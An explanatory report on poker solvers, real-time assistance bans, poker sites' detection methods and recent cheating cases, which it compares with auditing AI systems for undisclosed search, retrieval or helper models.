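# Solver assistance in online poker and the audit of AI systems for undisclosed tools

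## What is a poker solver, and what counts as hidden help?

A poker solver is a program that computes a near-equilibrium strategy for a given poker situation. The strategy specifies what to do with each possible hand, and how often, so that an opponent has almost nothing to exploit. Serious players study with solvers between sessions, but online poker sites forbid them to consult one during a hand, a practice called real-time assistance (RTA). The ban is hard to enforce because the solver can run on a phone or second computer that the site can't access. People who audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar difficulty, because a company may present a system's answers as the work of one language model when they also draw on a search engine, a store of documents, a different model or a human being.

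This report mostly concerns no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three shared cards, later a fourth, and finally a fifth (the "river"), with more betting after each stage. A player can check (pass without betting) or bet, and anyone facing a bet must fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). "No-limit" means that players can bet everything they have on the table. All bets go into the pot. If everyone else folds, the last player left takes the pot. Otherwise, the remaining players show their cards after the last round of betting, and the best five-card hand wins. Players measure results in big blinds. The big blind is a forced bet that one player posts before the deal.

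### Equilibrium play and the pot-sized bet

Private cards are hidden, so a player who always plays the same hand the same way gives information away. If someone bets only strong hands, opponents will soon stop calling. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues therefore define a strategy as a set of probabilities over the available actions, one set for every situation the player can tell apart. A mixed strategy varies the action taken with the same cards, for instance by betting 70% of the time and checking 30%. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Poker players call an equilibrium strategy GTO, for "game theory optimal". In a two-player game, a player who follows one is guaranteed to do no worse on average than the game's built-in value, however the opponent plays.

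The river is the clearest example because no more cards can change the result. Suppose the pot holds $100 and one player bets another $100. The bettor has either a certain winner or a certain loser, and the opponent, who cannot tell which, can only call or fold. Ferguson and Ferguson solve this model in *The Endgame in Poker* with what they call the indifference principle, in which each player chooses how often to take each action so that the other earns the same from either choice.

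A caller risks $100 to win $200, the original pot plus the bet. If a share *q* of the bets are bluffs, calling earns 200*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 300*q* − 100 on average. Folding earns nothing, so the two choices are equal when *q* is one third. If half of the bets were bluffs, each call would make $50 on average and the caller would never fold. If none were bluffs, the caller would always fold, and the bettor would never win more than the pot with a winning hand.

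The bettor's decision with a losing hand works the same way. Checking loses the pot but costs nothing more. A bluff wins $100 if the caller folds and loses $100 if the caller calls, so it breaks even when the caller folds exactly half the time. If the caller folded 60% of the time, each bluff would earn $20 on average, and the bettor should bluff with every losing hand. At 40%, each bluff would lose $20 on average, and the bettor should never bluff. So one third of the bets are bluffs, and the caller calls half the time. For a bet of size *b* into a pot of size *p*, the same algebra gives a folding rate of *b*/(*p* + *b*) and a bluffing share of *b*/(*p* + 2*b*), so with smaller bets, the caller folds less often and a smaller share of the bets are bluffs.

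The one-third figure is the share of bets that are bluffs. How often the bettor bluffs with a losing hand depends on how common winning hands are. If the bettor holds a winner 40 times in 100, the strategy is to bet all 40, bluff with 20 of the 60 losers and check the other 40. Once winners make up two thirds of the hands, the bettor always bets and the caller always folds.

The same numbers hold in a somewhat more complex game. In *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy give each player a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand and let the second player bet if the first one checks. With pot-sized bets, a third of the first player's bets are bluffs, all made with the worst hands, and the second player calls half the time. They also show that the first player has more than one optimal strategy. The first player can bet the top sixth of hands, or check those and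 bet the sixth just below them. Two flawless players can therefore play the same strong hand differently.

The usual measure of a single decision is expected-value loss, which is how much less the chosen action wins on average than the best action, as calculated by the solver. WPT GTO Trainer, a practice program, reports it in big blinds. In the river example, checking a hand that is certain to win collects $100, while betting it collects $100 half the time and $200 the other half, or $150 on average. The check therefore has an expected-value loss of $50. Bluffing with a losing hand and giving up with it both have a loss of zero.

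A player can have an expected-value loss of zero and still be exploitable. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expected-value mistakes, in which a player takes an action that the equilibrium never uses and that loses money against a perfect opponent, from frequency mistakes, in which a player takes a legitimate action too often or too rarely. In its rock-paper-scissors example, always playing rock against an opponent who picks at random has an expected-value loss of zero, yet anyone who notices the habit can beat it every time. In *A Pile of Non-Mistakes*, the professional player Galfond (2026) describes the same problem in poker. A player skips one uncomfortable break-even bluff after another, with no expected-value loss by the solver's numbers, and ends up bluffing too little. A low average loss is thus evidence of good decisions, but little evidence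 that the player mixes actions at the right frequencies.

### How a solver finds the numbers

Equations like the ones above can solve a toy game, but even two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes ("heads-up limit") has about 319 trillion points at which a player must act. Solvers approach games of that size by having a program play against itself and correct its errors. The standard method is counterfactual regret minimisation. Both sides start from an arbitrary strategy. After each round, the program works out, at every decision point, how much more or less each action would have earned than the mix of actions it used. This difference is the action's regret, and the program adds it to a running total for that action. In the next round, it plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals, a rule called regret matching. If calling has a total of 30 and folding a total of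 10, the program next calls 75% of the time. *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) refined this rule into a version at least roughly ten times faster.

On the river, too many bluffs tend to raise the caller's total for calling. More calls then make bluffs lose money, which raises the bettor's total for checking. With fewer bluffs, folding becomes the better choice again. The current strategies may swing back and forth for a long time, but their averages over all the rounds approach one third and one half. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (2014) gives a theorem that if neither side's total regret exceeds ε after *T* rounds, neither side can gain more than 2ε/*T* by deviating from the averaged strategies. Under regret matching, the bound on total regret grows only with the square root of *T*, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the limit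 on that gain.

In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that this approach had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, after a computation that ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines. The resulting strategy loses at most about a thousandth of a big blind per hand to the best possible opponent, too little to distinguish reliably from perfect play in a lifetime of hands. No-limit hold'em is far larger, and commercial solvers only approximate parts of it. *Poker solver*, a glossary entry from the training company Poker Skill, explains that the user supplies the range of hands each player might hold, the stack depths and a short list of permitted bet sizes. The program returns a grid of frequencies for every hand, such as "check 49%, bet small 22%, bet big 28%". Different inputs produce a different grid, so the solver's answer to a real hand depends on the assumptions the user chose.

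A player can get such an answer from storage or from a fresh computation. Until 2017, according to *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020), the leading programs grouped similar situations together and solved the simplified game in advance. Programs that searched for a strategy during play then brought the first victories over humans at no-limit. Provost and colleagues report that their own company's agent, which computes as it plays, beat Slumbot, a champion program with a precomputed strategy, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands over 150,000 hands. A strong professional wins around 5 against ordinary opposition. (The two programs differ in more than timing, so not all of that margin belongs to fresh computation.)

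A stored library gives a cheat an immediate answer, but it returns the closest match, which may assume a different bet size from the one on the table. A fresh solve fits the situation better and takes longer, though modern solvers need only seconds for some situations, according to Poker Skill's *RTA (real-time assistance)*.

### Solvers, HUDs and bots

Poker players also use other software that is easy to confuse with solvers. A HUD (head-up display) shows statistics about opponents on the table during play. In Hand2Note, a widely used program, it might show how often each opponent has voluntarily put money in the pot, how often they raised before the first shared cards were dealt, and how many hands these figures are based on. The player still has to decide how to respond to the statistics, whereas a solver produces a strategy and can do so without any data on the actual opponent.

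A bot plays by itself, choosing the action and clicking the button. *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024) describes a Siberian group, Bot Farm Corporation, whose mathematically gifted students built bots that outplayed human opponents for large profits. The British Gambling Commission's standard RTS 16, *Use of third party software*, distinguishes bots from assisted humans, requiring sites to warn customers that they may face either an automatic program or "a human aided by third party software". Poker sites do not always make this distinction, and a single clause in RedStar Poker's *Prohibited software during poker games* covers both. The difference matters for detection because a bot has to operate the client, the poker site's program on the player's device, while a human who reads advice off another screen operates it in the ordinary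 way.

A solver used for study becomes real-time assistance (RTA) when a player consults it during a hand. Poker Skill gives the example of a player facing a re-raise, who might reason the hand out, remember a solution studied last week, or type the situation into a solver and copy the result. Only the last is RTA, though all three can lead to the same call. The help can also come from a person, such as a friend who texts the answer.

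### Helpers behind a language model

A language model on its own turns text into more text, using what it learned in training, which is stored in its numerical parameters. Deployed systems usually surround it with other software. To add a search engine, the developer puts a description of the search tool into the model's input. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, the surrounding software intercepts it, runs the search, adds the results to the input and lets the model continue. Engineers call this a tool call. The user may see only the finished answer and perhaps a short delay.

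In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages relevant to the user's question in a document store or on the web and adds them to the model's input before the model generates any text. The model's output therefore plays no part in the decision to look something up. Software can also add a second language model's reply to the first model's input, or send the whole question to a different model from the one named to the user and pass back its reply. Users who see only the question and the answer may not be able to tell these arrangements apart.

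Such help can make a large difference, depending on the questions. In *Look It Up* (2025, revised August 2026), Kale tested commercial models on 783 factual questions with built-in search switched off and then on. All the answers predated the models' training cutoffs, so search was never strictly necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rose from 41.4% correct to 74.7%. It searched on 681 of the questions, which corrected 295 wrong answers but made 33 right ones wrong. Kale reports that OpenAI's larger GPT-5 rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but the paper's breakdown lists 418 questions that GPT-5 got wrong without search, more than twice as many as a score of 75.5% allows. The Claude Haiku 4.5 figures are the safer guide because they add up.

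Kale also wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed after training ended. No model answered any of them correctly without searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 60.8% with built-in search. It scored 85.3% with a simple external pipeline that ran a Google search and added a summary of the top two results to the input. The same model can therefore perform very differently depending on tools that its name does not indicate.

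### What the two cases share

Solver assistance in poker and undisclosed tool use in AI systems involve the same four parts: a performer (the poker player or the deployed model), a helper (a solver, a search engine, a document store, another model or a person), a declared condition (such as "unaided" or "this model only"), and an observer (the poker site or the auditor). The observer sees part of the exchange and has to judge whether the condition held. Undisclosed help comes from any outside source that shapes a decision or answer and that the observer hasn't been told about. The same search call can therefore be a selling point in one product and a breach in another, depending on what the operator declared.

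Poker sites and auditors of AI systems both have only a partial view of what they are checking. A poker site has the bets, their timing and whatever its client can report about the player's device. An auditor who works only from a system's inputs and outputs, in what specialists call a black-box audit, has less. Provost and colleagues combined the two settings in a poker benchmark in which language models played 5,000 hands each. They state that "no external tools or equity calculators were provided", which covers what they supplied themselves. The statement cannot by itself establish whether any tools ran behind the model companies' interfaces, although nothing in the paper suggests that any did.

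The game theorists Ferguson and Ferguson use the term "pseudo-game" for a contest in which one side is unaware of part of the game. They mention a California casino where an accomplice read cards through a hole in the ceiling and passed the information to a player. That kind of help supplies facts the player could not otherwise have, and a long enough run of unusually good folds might expose it. A solver only works out what to do with information the player already has, without revealing anyone's cards. A gifted or well-prepared player might have worked out the same thing alone. AI systems can receive either kind of help. A search engine can supply a fact that postdates the model's training, whereas a second model may contribute only better reasoning about the question.

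## Which kinds of help do poker sites forbid?

Poker operators forbid solver help during play but disagree about what counts as "during play" and about lesser aids such as charts and HUDs. GGPoker and PokerStars are large online sites with their own rules. iPoker is a network whose member sites, including RedStar Poker, share one set of rules. The World Series of Poker (WSOP) is a tournament series played mostly at physical tables, and WSOP Paradise is its event in the Bahamas. These operators' rules date from different years, and PokerStars may have changed its rules considerably since 2015.

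| May a player use... | GGPoker, 2025–26 | PokerStars, 2015 | iPoker, 2024 | WSOP Paradise, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a solver? | Not during play | Not while the client is open | Not while the client is open | Not in the tournament room |
| a library of stored solutions? | Not during play | Not while the client is open | Not while the client is open | Not in the tournament room |
| a printed chart? | Not during play | Yes, if basic | Yes, if basic | Not in the tournament room |
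| a HUD? | Only GGPoker's own | Yes, with plain statistics | Yes, with fewer features | No apps in the tournament room |
| advice from another person? | No | Sharing private cards is collusion | No explicit rule | No explicit rule, unless the help is electronic |
| any of these between sessions? | Yes, with poker software closed before play | Yes, for study tools, with the client closed | Yes, for study tools, with the client closed | Yes, outside the room |

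### What the rules cover

GGPoker's rule is the broadest. *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters* reported in 2025 that GGPoker counts any external tool as RTA if it gives an unfair advantage, influences decisions in real time or lets people perform beyond their natural ability. In practice the restriction applies during play, though the phrase about natural ability, read literally, could also cover strategy books. During play, players must make every decision without outside help and may not use charts of any kind, on a screen or on paper.

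PokerStars' *Third Party Tools and Services Policy Reference Guide* (2015) gives the most detailed explanation of which tools are allowed and which are forbidden. The guide sorted tools into three groups. Players could use simple charts and plain statistics at any time. They had to close solvers, advanced charts and calculators before opening the PokerStars client. They could never use bots, services that pooled hands from many players, or tools that gave advice on the current hand. PokerStars accepted that the makers of study tools were "legitimately trying to help players improve their games", and objected only to the use of these tools during play.

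iPoker divides tools in much the same way. On the list that RedStar Poker posts, PioSolver (a widely used solver) and ICMIZER (a tournament calculator) are among the programs that players must close while the client is running. A program that reads the current hand and recommends an action falls under the permanent ban. The list also puts "GTO" under the permanent ban, which looks inconsistent with allowing PioSolver between sessions. The likeliest reading is that iPoker means equilibrium advice taken directly from a live table.

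HUDs are harder to classify because they display information about opponents without recommending an action. PokerStars allowed a HUD to show numbers from hands the player had taken part in, but not to sort opponents into types or switch automatically to the statistics most relevant to the current situation. iPoker has made Hand2Note turn off similar features at its tables, including displays that change with a player's position and coloured markers that separate weak players from regulars. GGPoker allows only the HUD built into its own client, according to Patrickson's *GGPoker Third-Party Software Ban* (2026).

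PokerStars' HUD rules allowed software to report facts but not to interpret them. A program could show a player the chance of beating a random hand and the pot odds, which are the price of a call relative to the pot. But it could not change the colour of the text when the first number exceeded the second, because that amounted to telling the player to call. It also could not report that a starting hand belonged to "group 2" in a published ranking, even though players could look up a simple ranking themselves on a printed sheet.

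The same distinction applied to scripts that place bets. Players were allowed to save clicks by setting one key to bet 65% of the pot after the first three shared cards and 55% after the fourth. A key that bet 70% when two of the first three cards shared a suit, and 50% when all three suits differed, broke the rules because it also made part of the strategic decision.

### Why timing matters

Sites let players memorise a solution but not look it up during a hand, even though the resulting bet may be the same. A ban on studying would be almost impossible to enforce, because a site would have to police what people read and remember away from the tables. It would also penalise preparation, which most players consider part of the skill of poker.

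Looking up an answer also gives a player much more help than studying does. Hold'em has 169 types of starting hand (13 pairs, 78 combinations of two ranks in the same suit and 78 in different suits). A chart that gives one action for each type in each of six seats has 1,014 entries. It fits on a page, and a diligent player can learn it because neighbouring entries tend to be alike. Distinguishing ten stack sizes increases the chart to 10,140 entries, and adding five kinds of earlier betting increases it to 50,700, even though it covers only decisions made before any shared cards are dealt. Nobody remembers all of these entries accurately, but a player with the file open can find any of them in seconds.

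PokerStars used a similar idea to decide which charts were "basic". It allowed one or two tables that would fit on an A4 sheet, or a chart with only two or three simple dimensions, such as starting hand, seat and a rough range of stack sizes. Anything that needed electronic navigation was too advanced, as was material comprehensive enough to make unrelated players play very similarly. This last test is more about the effect on the game than the format, because when many customers follow the same detailed instructions, their opponents are in effect playing against those instructions.

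The rule that sites enforce is often broader than the definition of RTA. PokerStars and iPoker forbid solvers whenever the client is open, even if the player is only waiting for a game. PokerStars' reason was that it could not detect whether an account was actively playing. In *Can I Use ICMIZER and PokerStars at the Same Time?*, Kuzub advises ICMIZER's customers to close the calculator before playing and to close PokerStars before studying.

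### Hard cases

Poker sites differ on whether a player may consult a chart pinned to the wall above the screen. PokerStars' 2015 rules allowed a simple chart, and the site acknowledged that it could not enforce a stricter rule because players could still refer to a paper copy. GGPoker forbids the same chart during play. Its rule is easier to understand and avoids arguments about what is "basic", but its client cannot detect a paper chart, so the site relies almost entirely on players' honesty in such cases.

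A solver left open for someone else's hands is more awkward. Suppose a coach analyses a student's old hands in a solver while playing online. If nothing on the solver's screen bears on the coach's own cards, this isn't RTA. It still breaks the PokerStars and iPoker rules, because the client is open. Under GGPoker's definition of RTA the coach might have a defence, since the solver influenced no decision at the table. (A separate GGPoker rule from October 2026 now bars the solver if it runs on the same computer.)

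The stricter approach will sometimes catch harmless behaviour, but a site that finds a solver running doesn't have to prove which hand it was for. The coach's behaviour may not be harmless either, because the student's hand may resemble one that the coach has to play two minutes later. Studying it would then help the coach play, even if the coach never typed in a live hand.

Help can also come from a person looking at a shared screen. In October 2025, the third-place finisher in GGPoker's GGMillion$ tournament, who plays as Buzzcut, publicly accused the winner of sharing a screen through meeting software during the final table and taking live advice from other players, including a GGPoker ambassador. According to Buzzcut, the winner later thanked the ambassador in a group chat "for the coaching", and the ambassador sent Buzzcut a message apologising for giving real-time advice. Buzzcut also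 says that, in a half-hour phone call, the ambassador called the practice common, estimated that 90% of final-table players did the same and promised never to do it again.

The chat message is ambiguous, because the coaching could have happened before the final table. The apology would be much stronger evidence, but the account of it comes from Buzzcut, who had a personal stake in the result. The 90% figure is weak evidence of how common such help is, since it is a second-hand report of a remark by someone defending their own conduct.

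If the allegation is true, the winner broke GGPoker's rule even if nobody opened a solver. An adviser watching a shared screen would normally see the player's private cards. PokerStars treated a tool or service that shared those cards with other players as collusion, though it made an exception for live streams on sites such as Twitch. iPoker's posted rules are less clear, because they refer to tools, services and software, and a friend giving free advice is not clearly any of these.

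The 2024 WSOP Main Event raised a similar problem at a live table. Jonathan Tamayo won the tournament, and observers saw his supporters using RTA software on a laptop on the rail, the spectators' area, during the final table. This led to a dispute over whether he had an unfair advantage. *New Rules for WSOP Paradise*, an article from later that year, reports that nobody had broken a rule. The software's presence also doesn't show that Tamayo received advice on a hand he was still playing. Advice given between hands would fall outside the narrow definition of RTA, although at a final table the next similar decision may be only minutes away.

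For WSOP Paradise in December 2024, organisers banned charts, apps and all other electronic assistance inside the tournament room, for spectators as well as players. Because the rule depends on where help is used, officials no longer have to work out whether a hand was in progress when someone consulted a laptop, or whether the advice reached the player in time. A player can still study in a hotel room during a break and return with a better plan.

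### How the rules changed in 2026

The largest recent change followed a different kind of cheating. In late September 2026, a security researcher who posts as WolfSec0x0 reported that an attacker had used compromised poker tools to plant remote-access software on the Windows computers of about 30 online poker players. The researcher found that the attacker could watch victims' screens during real-money games, control the mouse and keyboard, and copy files (Schult, 2026, *High-Stakes Poker Community Accuse Paul Gregg Of Cheating*). Watching alone was enough to cheat because the screens showed the victims' private cards.

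The compromised programs included Jurojin, which arranges poker tables on the screen and provides keyboard shortcuts, and a similar tool, Intuitive Tables. According to *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives* (Miller, 2026), Jurojin's makers said that from June 2025 to January 2026 the attacker sometimes replaced the update sent to one group of users with a tampered version. The victims had installed ordinary software and received the malicious code through its normal updates.

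Suspicion centred on an account in the name of Paul Gregg. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) reports that the professional Ignacio Moron puts losses to the account at about $100,000 to $200,000, including $60,000 in 15 minutes. Another poker site had earlier banned the account and confiscated $100,000. Patrick Leonard, an ambassador for that site, recalled that its staff did not know exactly what the player was doing, but that the player obviously had more information than anyone else. The public case against Gregg personally consists of accusations by other players and reports in the poker press.

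Secretly seeing an opponent's cards is a different offence from using a solver, and usually far more profitable. In the earlier example of a $100 bet into a $100 pot on the river, where one third of the bets are bluffs, a caller with a perfect solver can do no better than break even. A caller who can see the bettor's cards folds to every winning hand and calls every bluff, collecting $200 each time, or about $67 on average for each bet faced. A solver cannot provide this advantage because it gives the same advice whether or not the bettor is bluffing.

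GGPoker responded on 15 October 2026 by banning automation tools and all third-party poker software, meaning poker programs made by anyone other than GGPoker. *GGPoker Bans All Third-Party Poker Software After Security Incident* (Walsh, 2026) lists the ten programs GGPoker named. They include Jurojin, Intuitive Tables, the equity calculator Equilab and three trackers (PokerTracker 4, Holdem Manager 3 and Hand2Note), which store hand histories and compute statistics from them. GGPoker said it can't see or control how each outside tool handles information. With the ban, it announced several technical checks, including one for players whose decisions fit their opponents' hidden cards too well.

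Accounts differ on how much this changed. USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note* (2026) describes the end of a long-standing allowance for HUDs, trackers and table managers. Patrickson, who writes for a website that earns commission from GGPoker, maintains that GGPoker never allowed an outside HUD. USPoker's article also cites a report that many of the listed programs were already barred from GGPoker's tables, which supports Patrickson's account. The change is that GGPoker's client will not run while any of these programs is open on the same computer. This most affects people who play on several sites at once and need a tracker for the others.

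According to Patrickson, the ban applied from the October announcement, but GGPoker scheduled automatic enforcement for 1 December. USPoker reports that from then on the client was to look for banned programs and warn players who had them open, and that players who ignored the warning could be suspended or permanently banned. It is not yet clear how the system has worked since then. Toolmakers can get off the warning list only by removing all compatibility with GGPoker's network.

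GGPoker still permits ordinary window managers such as PowerToys and Rectangle. Miller interprets the rule as separating software that reads or reacts to the game from software that only moves windows. That doesn't quite fit the list of banned programs because, as Patrickson points out, two of them, Jurojin and StarsCaption, mainly arrange tables and provide shortcuts. GGPoker seems instead to ban anything built for poker, along with general tools that can automate actions. This is much stricter than the older approach. GGPoker's new rule bans AutoHotkey, a general scripting program, for any use, whereas in 2015 PokerStars named it as acceptable for tasks such as betting the pot with one key, provided that the script made no strategic decisions.

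The ban is thus mainly a response to a security risk on players' computers. Running a solver alongside the GGPoker client is now a breach even when the solver is idle. The ban doesn't change the rule on consulting a solver on a phone, which the RTA rule already prohibited.

### What regulators require

British regulation largely lets operators choose their own rules. Under RTS 16, the Gambling Commission requires a site to tell players whether it permits third-party software and, if so, which types. A site could therefore allow solvers at the table if it told players so. If a site prohibits a type of software, it must take measures intended to deter, prevent and detect its use. A site may describe the features that make software acceptable or unacceptable instead of publishing a full list of programs.

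A broader standard, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 11*, applies to all cheating and collusion. Operators must keep records that allow them to investigate, be able to suspend accounts, and monitor whether their procedures work. The accompanying guidance suggests recording who played at which table, how much each account won or lost, and every bet or action. It also suggests looking for players who often share a table, suspicious patterns such as "chip dumping" (deliberately losing chips to a partner), and unusual gameplay statistics.

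Sites must also publish their policies on cheating and on recovered funds, and explain how to complain about a suspected cheat. Under the guidance, an operator that closes an account after an investigation should keep the evidence, the reason for the investigation and its outcome. Neither RTS 11 nor RTS 16 sets a minimum detection rate or specifies how strong the evidence must be before a site closes an account, so operators can meet the same standard with very different systems.

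Ontario gives operators less freedom. Its regulator, AGCO, requires them to take measures against bots and any software that gives a player an unfair advantage. They must also tell players that such software is not permitted and that using it counts as cheating. The standard does not define "unfair advantage" in terms of charts, HUDs or solvers, so operators still have to decide which tools count as ordinary preparation.

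## What can a site see when the solver runs on a second machine?

In September 2020, two former flatmates of the German player Fedor Kruse publicly accused him of using a solver in high-stakes online games (Nuwwarah, 2020, *Fedor Kruse Accused of Using Solver to Cheat in High-Stakes Cash Games*, PokerNews). They said Kruse played on one computer and kept a solver open on another, where he found a stored solution that fitted the hand and followed it. They said he used two computers to evade the poker sites' mouse tracking.

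The evidence the flatmates posted on a poker forum was uneven. One photograph shows four poker tables on one monitor and a solver on another, but nothing in it identifies the player. The messages are more damaging. In one exchange, a person the flatmates identify as Kruse discusses a hand from an account with Kruse's PokerStars screen name. When the other person remarks that a solver was involved anyway, the reply begins "Yes". Elsewhere the same person mentions a "dream machine" and promises to play some cheaper games without it. *GGPoker Responds to Cheating Scandal With Bans and Warnings* (2020) reports the flatmates' claim that Kruse admitted using solvers during play when they confronted him. He had not replied publicly when Nuwwarah's report appeared.

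The flatmates were not neutral witnesses, because they had bought a share of Kruse's results while already suspecting him. They later acknowledged that this was wrong. One of them supplied a spreadsheet showing winnings of $92,408 in about two weeks. That is roughly nine full stacks at the $10,000 tables Kruse had moved up to, and a good player can win that much in that time by luck.

They said they had reported their suspicions to PokerStars and went public because nothing had happened to him. The sites may still have noticed something, since operators seldom discuss open investigations. But the public case rested on what people in the same flat had seen and saved.

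GGNetwork, the group of sites that includes GGPoker, had hosted many of the games. In response, it called the idea that RTA was undetectable "patently false". It said its staff first analysed hands to see whether someone had played like a solver, and then looked at "a variety of other factors" to decide whether RTA was the reason. It did not list those factors. Besides the betting decisions, a site can draw on data from the player's device, the timing of each action, links between accounts, cameras, and reports from people who know the player.

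### Programs on the player's computer

PokerNews' *What Is Real-Time Assistance (RTA)?* (2020) explains that assistance can be fully automatic or require the player to enter the hand. An automatic tool has to get the cards and bets from the poker client, usually by capturing the screen or reading files that the client saves. Either method can leave traces on the computer running the client. A player who types the hand into a phone doesn't need a program to capture the screen or read those files.

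The simplest check is a scan in which the client gets a list of running programs from the operating system and compares it with a list of forbidden ones. The makers of PLO Trainer, a practice program for the four-card game pot-limit Omaha, tell customers in *Can I use the PLO Trainer while Playing Online Poker?* that leaving it open beside a poker client will bring a warning from the operator "or worse".

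A scan works well against a solver in another window on the same computer. But the operating system lists only the programs on its own computer, so the scan gives the same result whether or not a solver is running on a phone beside the keyboard. Adding more programs to the banned list doesn't change this.

Finding a suspicious program also doesn't show how the player used it. On 29 September 2026, the Winning Poker Network (WPN), whose sites include ACR Poker (also known as Americas Cardroom), contacted players after its checks found software that could give someone else remote access to their devices. ACR Poker pointed out that people use such software for work meetings and technical support, and that finding it doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

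WPN then examined more than two million hands from players whose devices had MeshAgent, a remote-management program. According to Americas Cardroom, the network found no evidence that any of these players had used knowledge of opponents' private cards. About 200,000 of the hands belonged to Paul Gregg, the player at the centre of that autumn's accusations. WPN closed his account anyway, citing other information from its investigation and from other operators. It reviewed only its own games, and it checked whether players had used knowledge of private cards, not whether they had used a solver.

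### Blocking copies of the screen

GGPoker announced Screen Guard in October 2026 as part of a security package. Miller reports that it keeps GGPoker's tables and lobby out of screenshots, recordings and remote-viewing apps, even while screen-sharing software is running. WPN has a similar feature called ScreenShield. Windows lets a program exclude its window from what other programs can capture, and both features probably rely on something like this. The player's own monitor still shows the table as usual.

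Blocking screen capture is a real obstacle for assistance software that reads cards from the screen. Companies have sold real-time assistance openly. *GTOHero Ltd*, a ruling by Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, concerns a paid Reddit advertisement from January 2025 for an app that the seller called "Real Time Assistance (RTA)". Blocking would also have interfered with the screen sharing alleged at the GGMillion$ final table in 2025. An adviser would not have seen the table, although the winner could still have read out the cards.

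The protection is incomplete even against copying, because it applies only to certain capture methods, according to USPoker's *ACR Poker Rolls Out ScreenShield on WPN After Remote-Access Concerns* (2026). WPN planned to switch it on for everyone from 4 November 2026, with a setting that lets players turn it off to stream, record or work with a coach. A dishonest player can use the same setting, though the network could record who does.

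Blocking screen capture may leave no evidence that anyone attempted it. Safetica's *Screen capture blocking*, a help page for a comparable feature in office security software, explains that the product doesn't detect capture attempts, so it has nothing to log. If a poker site's version works the same way, it can stop a tool from reading the table without the site learning that someone tried.

### The person between the two machines

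When a player reads the cards on one screen, enters them into a solver on another device and then clicks the recommended action on the first, the two devices never have to exchange any data. If the solver needs the internet, it connects to the solver company, and the poker site has no part in that connection.

The client can send the site the player's chosen action, the size of any bet, the time of each click and perhaps how the mouse moved. A solver on a second machine can affect those records only by changing what the player does or when. If an unaided player did the same things at the same times, the records would be identical, and the site could not tell the two players apart by scanning the first computer more thoroughly.

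The second machine no longer has to be powerful. Pitt (2026), in *More Powerful Than Ever*, describes a new feature from the training company GTO Wizard that solves tournament decisions made before any shared cards are dealt. It uses the independent chip model (ICM), which converts a player's chips into an estimated share of the prize money. Customers used to wait around 30 minutes for such a calculation. It now takes seconds, and they can run it from a phone.

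Mouse data is most useful when the solver runs on the same computer as the poker table. Before a difficult decision, the player may move the pointer off the table, click in another window and come back. If the solver is on a second device, the pointer just stops for a while, as it also does when a player is thinking or has stepped away. Sites have a better chance of detecting bots, because a bot has to produce the clicks itself. But a member of WPT Global's staff said in *An Inside Look on How WPT Global and A5 Labs Ensure Game Integrity in Online Poker* (2024) that no one could guarantee that the site was free of bots.

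A lookup takes time, so pauses are a more promising clue. In October 2024, players in Michigan accused Kevin Ruscitti, who had just won an online World Series of Poker event, of using RTA. One of them, Ryan Hiller, told PokerNews that Ruscitti usually acted at once but occasionally took 30 seconds on the river and then bet one and a half times the pot (*WSOP Suspends Michigan Online POY Following Bracelet Win as Pros Allege RTA*). Ruscitti denied using RTA and described himself as "a wild player" who makes big calls and runs big bluffs.

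One would expect a long pause before an unusual bet both from a player looking up a solver's answer and from an honest player, because unusual bets tend to come up in difficult situations, which take longer. Hiller noticed the pattern after becoming suspicious for other reasons, and suspicion makes it easier to remember the pauses that fit. A fairer test would compare Ruscitti's pauses with other players' in equally hard spots and allow for the number of tables each person was playing.

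Average response times are much less useful. If a player looks up 2% of decisions and spends 15 extra seconds on each, the average rises by only 0.3 seconds. In GeoComply's interview *A5 Labs Head of Security John Andress explains*, Andress, whose company works with WPT Global, uses chess as an example. He says a weak player who suddenly competes with a grandmaster is easy to catch, but a sophisticated user may take only "a little nudge here or there" from the computer.

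### Accounts, cameras and witnesses

Poker sites also look for links between accounts. The Gambling Commission suggests investigating players who share both an address and a table, and preventing anyone from taking more than one seat at a table. Such links can expose collusion, or one person playing under several names. They are much weaker evidence of solver use, because a solver doesn't need a poker account. Sharing an address can also be innocent. Kruse and his accusers had lived in the same Vienna apartment.

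GeoComply's *Poker Integrity*, a page advertising its detection service, says that "deeper device intelligence" will expose real-time assistance instantly. That may be possible when the help leaves a trace on the poker computer, such as a remote-control session. Such a service has nothing to measure on a separate phone that never connects to the poker site. Links between accounts still help after a site has caught someone, because they can show which other accounts have used the same device.

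A camera can record things that software on the poker computer cannot, such as a second device on the desk or another person in the room. Online chess shows how hard the footage can be to interpret. After the final of the PRO Chess League in September 2020, the organisers disqualified the Armenian grandmaster Tigran Petrosian. Some people who watched the webcam footage thought he looked as if he was glancing down at a device on his lap. He vehemently denied it. McShane, a grandmaster who writes about chess for *The Spectator*, found no particular grounds for suspicion in Petrosian's moves or results, and wondered what had persuaded the organisers.

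Looking down is ambiguous evidence, but a second camera behind the player could show what they were looking at. An operator could reasonably ask for this at a final table with a large prize. It would be much harder across thousands of ordinary games, because staff would have to watch the footage and many players would object to being filmed at home. In poker, unlike chess, a camera positioned to show the player's screen also records private cards, so anyone who obtained the live picture could use it to cheat.

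Playing in a supervised room avoids much of this problem, since officials can see the phones and laptops. But people then can't play from home, which is the main attraction of online poker.

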